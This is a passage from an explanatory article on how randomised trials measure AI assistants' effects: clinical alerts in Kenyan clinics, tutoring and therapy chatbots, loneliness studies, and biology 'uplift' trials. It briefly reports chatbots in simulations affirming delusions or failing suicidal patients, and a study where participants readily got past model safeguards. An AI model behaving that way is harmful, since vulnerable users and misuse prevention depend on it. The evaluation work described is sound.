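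Stratifying by clinic would have helped balance the arms, though not perfectly, because officers see different numbers of patients and some work at several clinics. The later trial randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and Agweyu and colleagues do not mention stratifying by clinic. In the earlier study, Penda divided the officers at each clinic equally between the two groups, yet one region supplied 43% of visits with AI Consult and 34% of those without.

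### What officers did with serious alerts

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, and was neutral about 40. It rated the other 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 in the worst category.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%) and justified in 284. Even if all 195 fully followed alerts were among the unjustified responses, officers rejected all or part of the advice without good reason in at least 521 cases. Ignoring good advice was therefore a much more common problem than receiving bad advice, as it was for the physicians in the dermatology study.

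This limits what the randomised trial can show about the model. It tested whether offering AI Consult helped under ordinary conditions, with no added incentives to use it. Officers might have achieved more if they had acted on more of the sound advice. In the earlier study, 35% to 40% of visits at first ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then coached the officers who had access and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% for these officers and stayed at 40% for those without access. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by about 4% before the coaching and 13% afterwards, though both estimates are imprecise.

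Some officers may also have had reasons that did not appear in the notes. In the earlier study, officers complained that AI Consult suggested drugs they could not get locally. One said it flagged injections as a problem even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

A rate of 4.2% can still mean many bad alerts. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them produced one red alert each, and the panel's sample was typical, officers would see nearly 6,000 unsafe or inappropriate red alerts a year. They would not follow all of them, but that is enough to need continuing review.

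Reviewing red alerts also cannot reveal the problems that AI Consult missed. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow, and still 34% where it was green.

### Calculating the number of patients

Investigators planning a trial choose the smallest difference that they want to detect, then calculate how many patients they need. If the shares of patients with the outcome in the two arms are p₁ and p₂, the number per arm is

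n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 per arm.

Applied to the endpoints at Penda, with a reduction of about a quarter in each, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Endpoint | Reduction | Patients per arm |
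|---|---|---|
| Error in the treatment plan | 57% to 43% | About 200 |
| Not feeling better | 4.3% to 3.2% | About 4,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% to 0.3% | About 55,000 |
| Death | 0.06% to 0.045% | About 366,000 |

These numbers assume that patients are independent of one another, but patients of the same officer are not. A careful officer's patients will all tend to do a little better, so each additional one provides less new information. Investigators allow for this by multiplying n by the design effect,

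1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of patients per cluster. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. It is 0 if officers make no difference and 1 if all patients of the same officer have the same outcome.

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056. Even this small correlation increases the number of patients needed by half. A trial to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would need about 16,200 patients per arm, or 32,400 in total, treated by about 360 officers.

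If the assumed ICC is right, Penda's 103 officers could not have provided 80% power to detect this effect, however many patients they saw. As the number of patients per officer (m) grows, the trial's effective sample size approaches the number of officers divided by the ICC. For 103 officers, that limit is about 18,300 independent patients, and the trial would need the equivalent of 21,600.

The researchers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per arm before allowing for clustering. Allowing for clustering and for losing contact with 10% of patients brings the total to about 7,700, and they aimed for 9,000. But a 50% reduction was optimistic. If the true reduction was 25%, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If it was 6.5%, as in the earlier example, a conclusive trial would need about 176,000 patients per arm even without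 clustering. The earlier study had barely ended when enrolment began, so its finding of a modest effect on errors came too late to guide the plan.

For hospital admission or death, the formula gives about 110,000 patients across both arms. Agweyu and colleagues similarly found in simulations that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave WEMU a figure of about 139,000. WEMU links this figure to treatment failure, but it is far above the 32,400 calculated for a 25% reduction in that endpoint, so it probably refers to the rarer events or to a smaller effect.

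### No difference found and no worse

An assistant that saves money or improves records may be worth having even if patients do no better, provided they do no worse. Showing that they do no worse requires a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of the equivalence test described earlier. Investigators first set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. They can conclude that the assistant is no worse only if the confidence interval excludes any loss as large as that margin.

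Suppose a health ministry would accept up to two extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The adjusted estimate from Penda is five fewer failures per 1,000, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more, so it would pass with that margin but fail with a margin of half a failure per 1,000. The unadjusted interval runs from about four fewer to seven more, even before allowing for clustering, and would fail with either margin. Nobody set a margin before the trial, and one set after seeing the results could be chosen to give either answer.

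The evidence on serious harm is much weaker. Seventeen patients in the control arm and 14 in the AI Consult arm died or were admitted to hospital. The confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 1.94, which would mean three or four extra deaths or admissions per 1,000 patients. Ruling out an increase of even one per 1,000 would take about 62,500 patients per arm, before adjusting for clustering.

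Reviewers found that AI Consult caused none of the serious events, which sets a tighter limit. By the rule of three, zero events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,560. But this assumes that reviewers can recognise an event that the assistant caused. They might notice a dangerous recommendation, but would find it much harder to tell whether a green light had stopped an officer from reconsidering.

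Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the earlier study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have AI Consult. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose officer had access, but in the first weeks the system did not display red alerts reliably. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the advice itself had created a new risk. These reports suggest ways the assistant might prevent harm, but not how often it would do so.

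Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract. They are rightly more cautious in their discussion, where they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and had no non-inferiority framework. They also warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that the two arms were equally safe.

### Process measures as stand-ins

Because trials with clinical endpoints need so many patients, many investigators rely on process measures. Agweyu and colleagues argue that the right primary outcome for a general-purpose assistant in primary care is an open question, because measures for any one disease capture too little of what the assistant does, and trials of admissions or deaths are often too large to run. They suggest that better diagnoses and treatment plans may eventually lead to better health. Process measures also give results quickly enough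 to test each new version of a model.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, make the opposing case that medical AI neglects the real outcomes of treatment. They compare it with medicine before the 1990s, when many decisions rested on expert opinion and many trials measured intermediate results such as the level of a substance in the blood. Such results can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

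Kaul and Khurshid focus mainly on how developers train and test models. They recommend making more use of patient databases as well as randomised experiments. Databases provide the large numbers of patients that trials lack, but comparisons within them suffer from the selection bias described at the start, because clinicians have reasons for giving a patient one treatment rather than another. Kaul and Khurshid's broader objection also applies to trials of assistants, because a physician's rating of a treatment plan is an opinion about what should help.

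The Penda studies give some reasons to distrust such ratings:

- **The assistant can change the notes without changing the care.** Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating the model's own writing. In the earlier study, notes were also longer with AI Consult, at about 600 characters against 490 by the end.
- **Raters disagree.** In the earlier study, two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.22.
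- **AI raters may favour AI-assisted work.** Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers who work with a language model may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

The trial's more specific measures are also less encouraging than the general ratings. It found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, antimalarial prescribing or treatment of high blood pressure, though the intervals were wide, so AI Consult may have improved some of these. Still, if treatment plans had improved as much as the ratings suggest, officers' prescriptions should show some of that improvement.

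Outcomes that depend on patients' behaviour can mislead too. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients whose medicines a physician had judged inappropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for an unnecessary antibiotic after the officer refused to prescribe it. An assistant that reduced unnecessary prescribing could therefore increase return visits, which count towards treatment failure in the randomised trial if symptoms have not resolved.

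A process measure is useful only if evidence connects it to health. If earlier trials have shown that a drug saves lives, the share of eligible patients who receive it is a strong stand-in for health outcomes, and an assistant that raises this share has very probably helped someone. An overall score for the quality of a note has no such evidence behind it, so it can justify a larger trial but not replace one. The University of Birmingham, where several of the Penda researchers work, nevertheless titled its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which describes clinicians' decisions rather than patients' health.

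Investigators can also reduce the number of patients they need by studying patients at higher risk. If treatment would fail in 8% of patients without the assistant, detecting a one-quarter reduction takes about 2,600 patients per arm before adjusting for clustering, compared with 10,800 at Penda's 2%. The result would apply only to similar patients, but a missed diagnosis is also most dangerous for them. For the rarest events, a trial could recruit clinicians from several health systems and follow patients through hospital and death records instead of by phone, provided the records are complete and linked to the clinic visits.

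## Effects that take weeks or months to appear

The trial at Penda followed patients for 14 days, which is long enough to learn whether a cough clears up but too short to learn whether someone with depression stays well. An assistant that helps at first can also cause harm later. A student who gets answers from it may practise less, a lonely person may stop calling friends, and someone reassured by a chatbot may see a doctor a month too late.

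A benefit can also fade. If a conversation lowers a distress score by 4 points and half of the remaining relief disappears every two weeks, 1 point remains after four weeks and almost nothing after three months. A study that measured distress only at the end of the conversation would report the full 4-point drop.

### Learning after the assistant is gone

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual books and notes, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or a redesigned tutor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the tutor's prompt included teachers' solutions and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. Students then took an exam without AI.

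| Compared with usual practice | Score during practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Redesigned tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Researchers who stopped measuring after the practice would have recommended both chatbots. The students would have agreed, since those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Bastani and colleagues think these students learned less because they used the chatbot as a crutch, asking it for solutions they should have worked out themselves.

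The exam came soon after the practice, so the trial measured learning over an hour or two. It cannot show whether the loss would have lasted all year, or whether students would eventually have found better ways to use the chatbot. The redesigned tutor avoided most of the harm but did not clearly help students learn more than books and notes did.

A later trial was more encouraging. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. Pupils who needed help with a mathematics problem chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. On the next topic, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems after help from LearnLM and 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. Performance on new problems is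 a better endpoint than performance on the problem the pupil had help with. But the result applies to a supervised AI tutor, and the next topic comes long before the end of the school year.

### The Therabot trial

Therapy chatbots need longer studies because symptoms change over weeks. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The developers trained its language model further on expert-written therapy dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

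The researchers recruited 210 American adults for the trial through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, daily prompts encouraged the Therabot group to chat. The prompts then stopped for four weeks, but the group could still use the chatbot.

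*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the Mental Elf's review of the trial, gives the changes in PHQ-9 scores. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

At four weeks, the arms differed by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and by 0.82 on concern about weight (0.26 to 1.37). These effects are large by the usual rule of thumb, though both intervals include fairly small ones.

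Clinicians often count a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful for a patient. The average changes in the two groups differed by less than that, but the threshold applies to one person's change, not to a difference between averages. If individual changes followed a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, about 57% of the Therabot group and 35% of the waiting list would have improved by at least 5 points in four weeks, a difference of about 22 people in every hundred.

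The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. Staff read its replies after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre, reports the same counts. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff stepped in about once per 1,000 messages. The chatbot could also direct people in crisis to emergency services or a hotline.

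### How much a waiting list can credit to the chatbot

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who were given the chatbot Therabot. That figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway, because people tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad, and many then recover somewhat without treatment. The waiting-list group improved 43% as much as the Therabot group by week four and 53% as much by week eight. So only about half of the 51% fall is a difference between having Therabot and waiting for it.

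That difference has several possible sources:

observed difference = effect of what the chatbot writes + effect of attention, daily prompts and hope + any harm done by waiting.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable evidence that comparing therapy with a waiting list makes it look more effective than it is, though the exact causes are unclear. The Therabot trial cannot separate the three terms.

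People on waiting lists sometimes improve. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a four-week trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, the waiting-list group improved by 0.54 standard deviations. The paper suggests that weekly questionnaires and the prospect of a new AI treatment may have helped them. If questionnaires help both arms equally, they do not bias the difference between arms, but anyone looking only at the chatbot arm would credit the chatbot with the questionnaires' effect.

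Comparing the chatbot with another activity removes much of the effect of attention and hope. The results of such trials are mixed:

- *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a generative tool with digital workbooks. People used the AI tool more, but their anxiety and depression did not fall significantly further.
- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better, but the groups did not differ significantly.
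- ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial with distressed university students, whose anxiety was lower after 12 weeks with a chatbot than after group therapy in person.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies in young people, combined 17 comparisons and found that chatbots of all kinds reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations just after use. For generative chatbots alone, the effect may have been large, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Together, these results make it likely that Therabot helped people more than waiting did, but they give much less reason to expect as large a gain over a workbook or a cheaper app.

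### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

A much longer trial seems at first to contradict the Therabot result. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Norell and colleagues randomised 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half could use Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. The others received a children's book every month and could contact the study staff.

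| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with clinically significant symptoms | Pregnant people and new parents, most with few symptoms |
| Purpose | Therapy | Answers to health questions |
| Comparison | Waiting list | Monthly children's books and optional contact with staff |
| Use | 260 messages on average | 98.4% asked at least one question |
| Encouragement | Daily prompts for four weeks | 50 cents per question, up to $45 |
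| Last measurement | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| Difference in PHQ-9 score | 3.71 points in the chatbot's favour | 0.23 points in the chatbot's favour |

The confidence interval for Rosie's effect on depression, measured by the PHQ-9, runs from 1.05 points better to 0.59 worse. For anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, the estimate was 0.10 points worse, with an interval from 0.77 better to 0.96 worse. A 6-point gain like Therabot's is far outside the interval for depression, but most of Rosie's participants could not have improved that much, because their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3 and the lowest possible score is 0.

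Rosie's results are compatible with the same proportional benefit as Therabot's. Therabot reduced depression scores by roughly a quarter beyond the improvement on the waiting list, and a quarter of a score of 3 is about 0.75 points, which lies inside Rosie's interval. The Rosie trial does show that offering such a chatbot to new mothers in general is unlikely to change their average mood much, but it does not show what a therapy chatbot would do for the minority with serious postnatal depression.

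Earlier pilots were too small to settle the question. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* randomised 29 women for three months, and Yue, Srikanth and colleagues tested a Spanish-language version with 30 mothers. With 15 people per arm, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

The year-long trial also tested for delayed care, which few chatbot studies measure. People with Rosie were 0.96 times as likely to have a postnatal check-up (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.01) and made 1.20 times as many emergency visits (0.83 to 1.74). Neither difference was significant, but the interval for check-ups includes a reduction of 8%.

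Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 1.40 times as many complications (1.02 to 1.92). Norell and colleagues say this needs further research. Mothers who ask a chatbot about symptoms may notice and report more of them, and with this many outcomes, one apparent harm could easily be chance. All of the outcomes were self-reported, and medical records would have helped show whether the Rosie group had more complications or just reported more of them.

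### Loneliness, dependence and heavy use

Many people also talk to general chatbots for company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomised people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations on personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

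The differences between the randomised groups were small and mixed. For example, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The more widely reported finding was that people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

The trial did not randomise the amount of use, so it cannot show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. A survey of more than 20,000 Americans, described in Sabah's *Dijital devrim depresyonu tetikliyor*, found that people who used chatbots daily for personal purposes were more likely to report at least moderate depression. It has the same limitation, because a large sample makes a correlation more precise but does not show what causes it.

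Correlational and randomised results differed widely in the Rosie trial. Within the chatbot arm, people who used Rosie more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher, but the average scores of the two arms differed by only 0.10 points. The heavier users probably scored higher because anxious mothers ask more questions. However, the randomised result does not quite rule out harm from heavy use. If half of the chatbot arm were heavy users and Rosie raised their scores by 1.63 points, the arm's average would rise by about 0.8 points, which is just inside the confidence interval.

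*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* raises another problem with the MIT and OpenAI trial. The trial's analysis used the people who chose their own topics as the reference group, but they could also talk about personal matters. The group with non-personal topics would have been a better placebo for emotional conversation. Still, every participant had ChatGPT, so no choice of reference group could show whether having it made people lonelier.

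Researchers could test the effects of heavy use directly by randomly assigning some participants a daily time limit. If people limited to 15 minutes a day became less lonely than people without a limit, that would show that the limit was the cause. Participants would also accept a limit more readily than four weeks without a chatbot.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about everyday interests. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

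The second finding is more informative than the first because it has a control group. Both groups talked with the same model, so the comparison separates the effect of the advice from the pleasure of a chat. The 75% figure has no such comparison. People whom a chatbot advised to exercise more may already have been planning to, and people may say they followed advice because it sounds better than ignoring it. Still, if even half of those who reported following the advice did so because of the chatbot, bad advice would affect many people.

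### Taking the assistant away, and keeping people in the study

A lasting benefit and a growing dependence can look the same while people still have the assistant. Therabot's users kept improving in weeks four to eight, but they could still open the app, so the result does not show what would happen without it. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a generative version of the chatbot Woebot with a scripted one among 160 adults, but the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. The trial with university students was better designed in this respect because the researchers assessed the students again three months after treatment ended.

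Randomising the withdrawal would be more informative still. Suppose that after two months investigators remove the chatbot from a random half of its users, and a month later the average depression scores are:

| Group | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Never had the chatbot | 12 |
| Still has the chatbot | 9 |
| Had the chatbot and lost it | 13 |

The chatbot helps by 3 points while people have it, but those who lose it end up 1 point worse off than if they had never used it. Without the group that loses access, the investigators would find only the 3-point benefit. They would need to measure more than once, since distress at losing a familiar tool may pass within days. They would also need to tell participants in advance that their access could end, and offer them other help.

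People drop out of long studies, and if those who leave did worse than those who stay, the average among the rest will be too favourable. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and each arm of the study has 100 people, half of whom improve by 6 points and half not at all. The true average improvement is 3 points in each arm. If 20 people in the chatbot arm who did not improve stop answering questionnaires, and nobody leaves the other arm, the remaining 80 will have improved by an average of 300 / 80 = 3.75 points, and the chatbot will appear to help.

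Seven of the Therabot trial's 210 participants withdrew. If all seven had been in the chatbot arm and none had improved, that arm's average gain would have been only about half a point smaller. Few long trials will lose so few people. Investigators can keep paying participants to answer questionnaires after they stop using the chatbot, because they still belong in an intention-to-treat analysis. Investigators should also report how the result would change if everyone who withdrew had done badly.

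Payment can affect the treatment itself, though. Rosie's users earned money for each question, so some may have asked questions they did not care about. Paying them to complete questionnaires instead would have kept people in the study without rewarding the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe.

### What counts as harm in a conversation

In a drug trial, an adverse event is any harmful event during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Conversations are harder to judge, because therapy can be painful when it works. Someone who talks about a death in the family may feel worse that evening and better a month later. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, adopt a distinction from research on human therapists:

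| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted event | Anything burdensome that happens during treatment | The user loses a job |
| Adverse treatment reaction | A side effect of treatment done correctly | The user sleeps badly after discussing an assault |
| Malpractice reaction | Harm from a mistake in treatment | The chatbot agrees that neighbours are spying on the user, who then confronts them |

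Published rates of adverse events in therapy with human therapists range from 3% to more than 50%, depending on the definition and on how researchers look for them. A 5% rate from a chatbot trial is therefore hard to interpret unless the trial defines adverse events, and many trials don't report them at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored adverse events, though some newer trials now do.

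Reading transcripts for dangerous replies will miss some harm. Steenstra and colleagues argue that harm in therapy usually builds up over many exchanges, for example when a therapist repeatedly dismisses a patient's feelings, and may appear only after the sessions end. They simulated 369 sessions between six AI systems and 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems, and found that some systems affirmed delusions or failed to calm a suicidal patient. Because simulated patients cannot be harmed, simulations cannot measure how often real users would be harmed.

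Investigators should also look for adverse events in the same way in both arms. Therabot's staff identified 15 safety concerns while reading the chats of one arm, but nobody read anything comparable from people on the waiting list, who may have had as many crises or more. The count can help decide how many staff a service needs, but it cannot show whether Therabot raised or lowered the risk. Investigators could compare the arms by regularly giving both the same questionnaires about worsening symptoms, self-harm, emergency visits and relationships.

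### When to step in and when to stop

A trial needs one rule for helping a person in danger and another for stopping the trial. The physicians who supervised AMIE could interrupt a chat live. That is impractical when people can use a chatbot at any hour for weeks, so staff usually respond afterwards, and the protocol has to set a deadline. In the first Rosie pilot, the chatbot sent the user emergency contacts as soon as it detected a possible emergency, and a clinical social worker contacted her within 24 hours. A day may be too long for someone who is suicidal, but a faster response costs more and makes the trial less like an unsupervised release.

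A rule for stopping the whole trial usually sets the number of serious events that would trigger it. If 1% of people like those in the trial would have a psychiatric emergency within eight weeks, we would expect about one emergency in a chatbot arm of 106 people, the size of Therabot's.

| Rule for pausing the trial | Chance of pausing if the chatbot is harmless (1% risk) | Chance of pausing if it triples the risk (3%) |
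|---|---|---|
| At least 2 emergencies | 29% | 83% |
| At least 4 emergencies | 2% | 39% |

The stricter rule would miss a tripling of the risk of emergencies more than half the time. The more cautious rule would miss it about one time in six, but would often pause a trial of a harmless chatbot. A pause need not end the trial. Independent clinicians can read the conversations, compare events in the two arms and decide whether to continue. For a small trial of vulnerable people, the more cautious rule is the better choice.

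## Measuring whether an assistant helps people do harm

An assistant that explains a laboratory method to a student could explain it just as well to someone who wants to make a weapon. Researchers study this risk with the same kind of trial they use to measure benefits. Because they cannot ask attackers to build weapons, they have volunteers attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills, some with an AI assistant and some with only the internet. Much of this work concerns biology, where materials are easier to obtain than in nuclear physics and lack of skill is one of the main obstacles.

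### Stand-in tasks and volunteers

The comparison group, which works without AI, gets internet access because an attacker without AI could still search online. Anthropic gives this reason for its own trials, in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists groups of only 8 to 10 people for Anthropic's trial and no trial for the other six.

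A written plan is a weak stand-in for an attack, because producing text is what a language model does best. Participants can hand in a plan they could never carry out. Laboratory tasks avoid this problem but are hard to choose. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five requirements, in order of importance:

- The task must be safe, even when novices make mistakes.
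- Very few people should be able to complete it without AI.
- It should resemble something that an attacker in a clearly described scenario would need to do.
- It should divide into parts, so that people who fail one part can still attempt the next.
- The measure of success should depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

These requirements can conflict, since a safer task may resemble an attack less. If a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds even with AI, the trial reveals little.

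In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three with only the internet. Tests confirmed the intended product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so these totals overstate what the volunteers could do alone.

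Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. An attacker might persist for months and learn to use the assistant well, while a paid student stops when the session ends. But the student has a fully equipped laboratory and does not have to hide the work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

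All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked AI tools for this group, including AI summaries in search results, and only four people later admitted to occasional AI use.

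Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The tasks used separate, low-risk materials, and the virus does not cause disease. Assessors tested the participants' samples without knowing who had used AI. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

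| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

In the bottom row, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and five of the 76 without it did. Two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher success rate. A one-sided test for a benefit of AI gave a p-value of 0.759.

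The difference in success rates between the arms is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −10 to +7, calculated with a method suited to small counts). The ratio of success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. The tasks proved much harder. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would have taken about 320 people per arm.

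Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at least somewhat. This estimate uses far more of the data than a comparison based on the nine successes alone, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task help predict results on the others.

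The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate confirmations would be, because they all came from the same people, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. At most, we can say that AI probably helped novices start sooner and get further.

The transcripts suggest why AI did not help more. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show hand movements directly.

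### Why a computer-based study found a much larger effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. With a starting point of 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3.

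This is consistent with the laboratory result, because the two studies measured different abilities. The answer to a computer-based problem is text or code, which a model can write by itself, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. In a laboratory, the novice has to do the work by hand and may fail even with perfect instructions.

The internet-only group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to find good instructions. Suppose that success requires both a sound plan and practical skill, and that one novice in ten has the skill. If 60% of the internet-only group find a sound plan and AI raises this to 90%, the share who succeed rises from 6% to 9%. In groups the size of Active Site's, about seven people would succeed instead of five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of that size.

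One result in the computer-based study fits this explanation. On a long virology problem, both groups received the key scientific paper, and participants with AI did no better than those with only the internet (0.534 against 0.582). The AI had less to add once everyone had the right document. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

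Zhang and colleagues' estimate has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But some of those participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and exam questions are a mild test of safeguards designed to stop weapons work.

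### When finding nothing is good news

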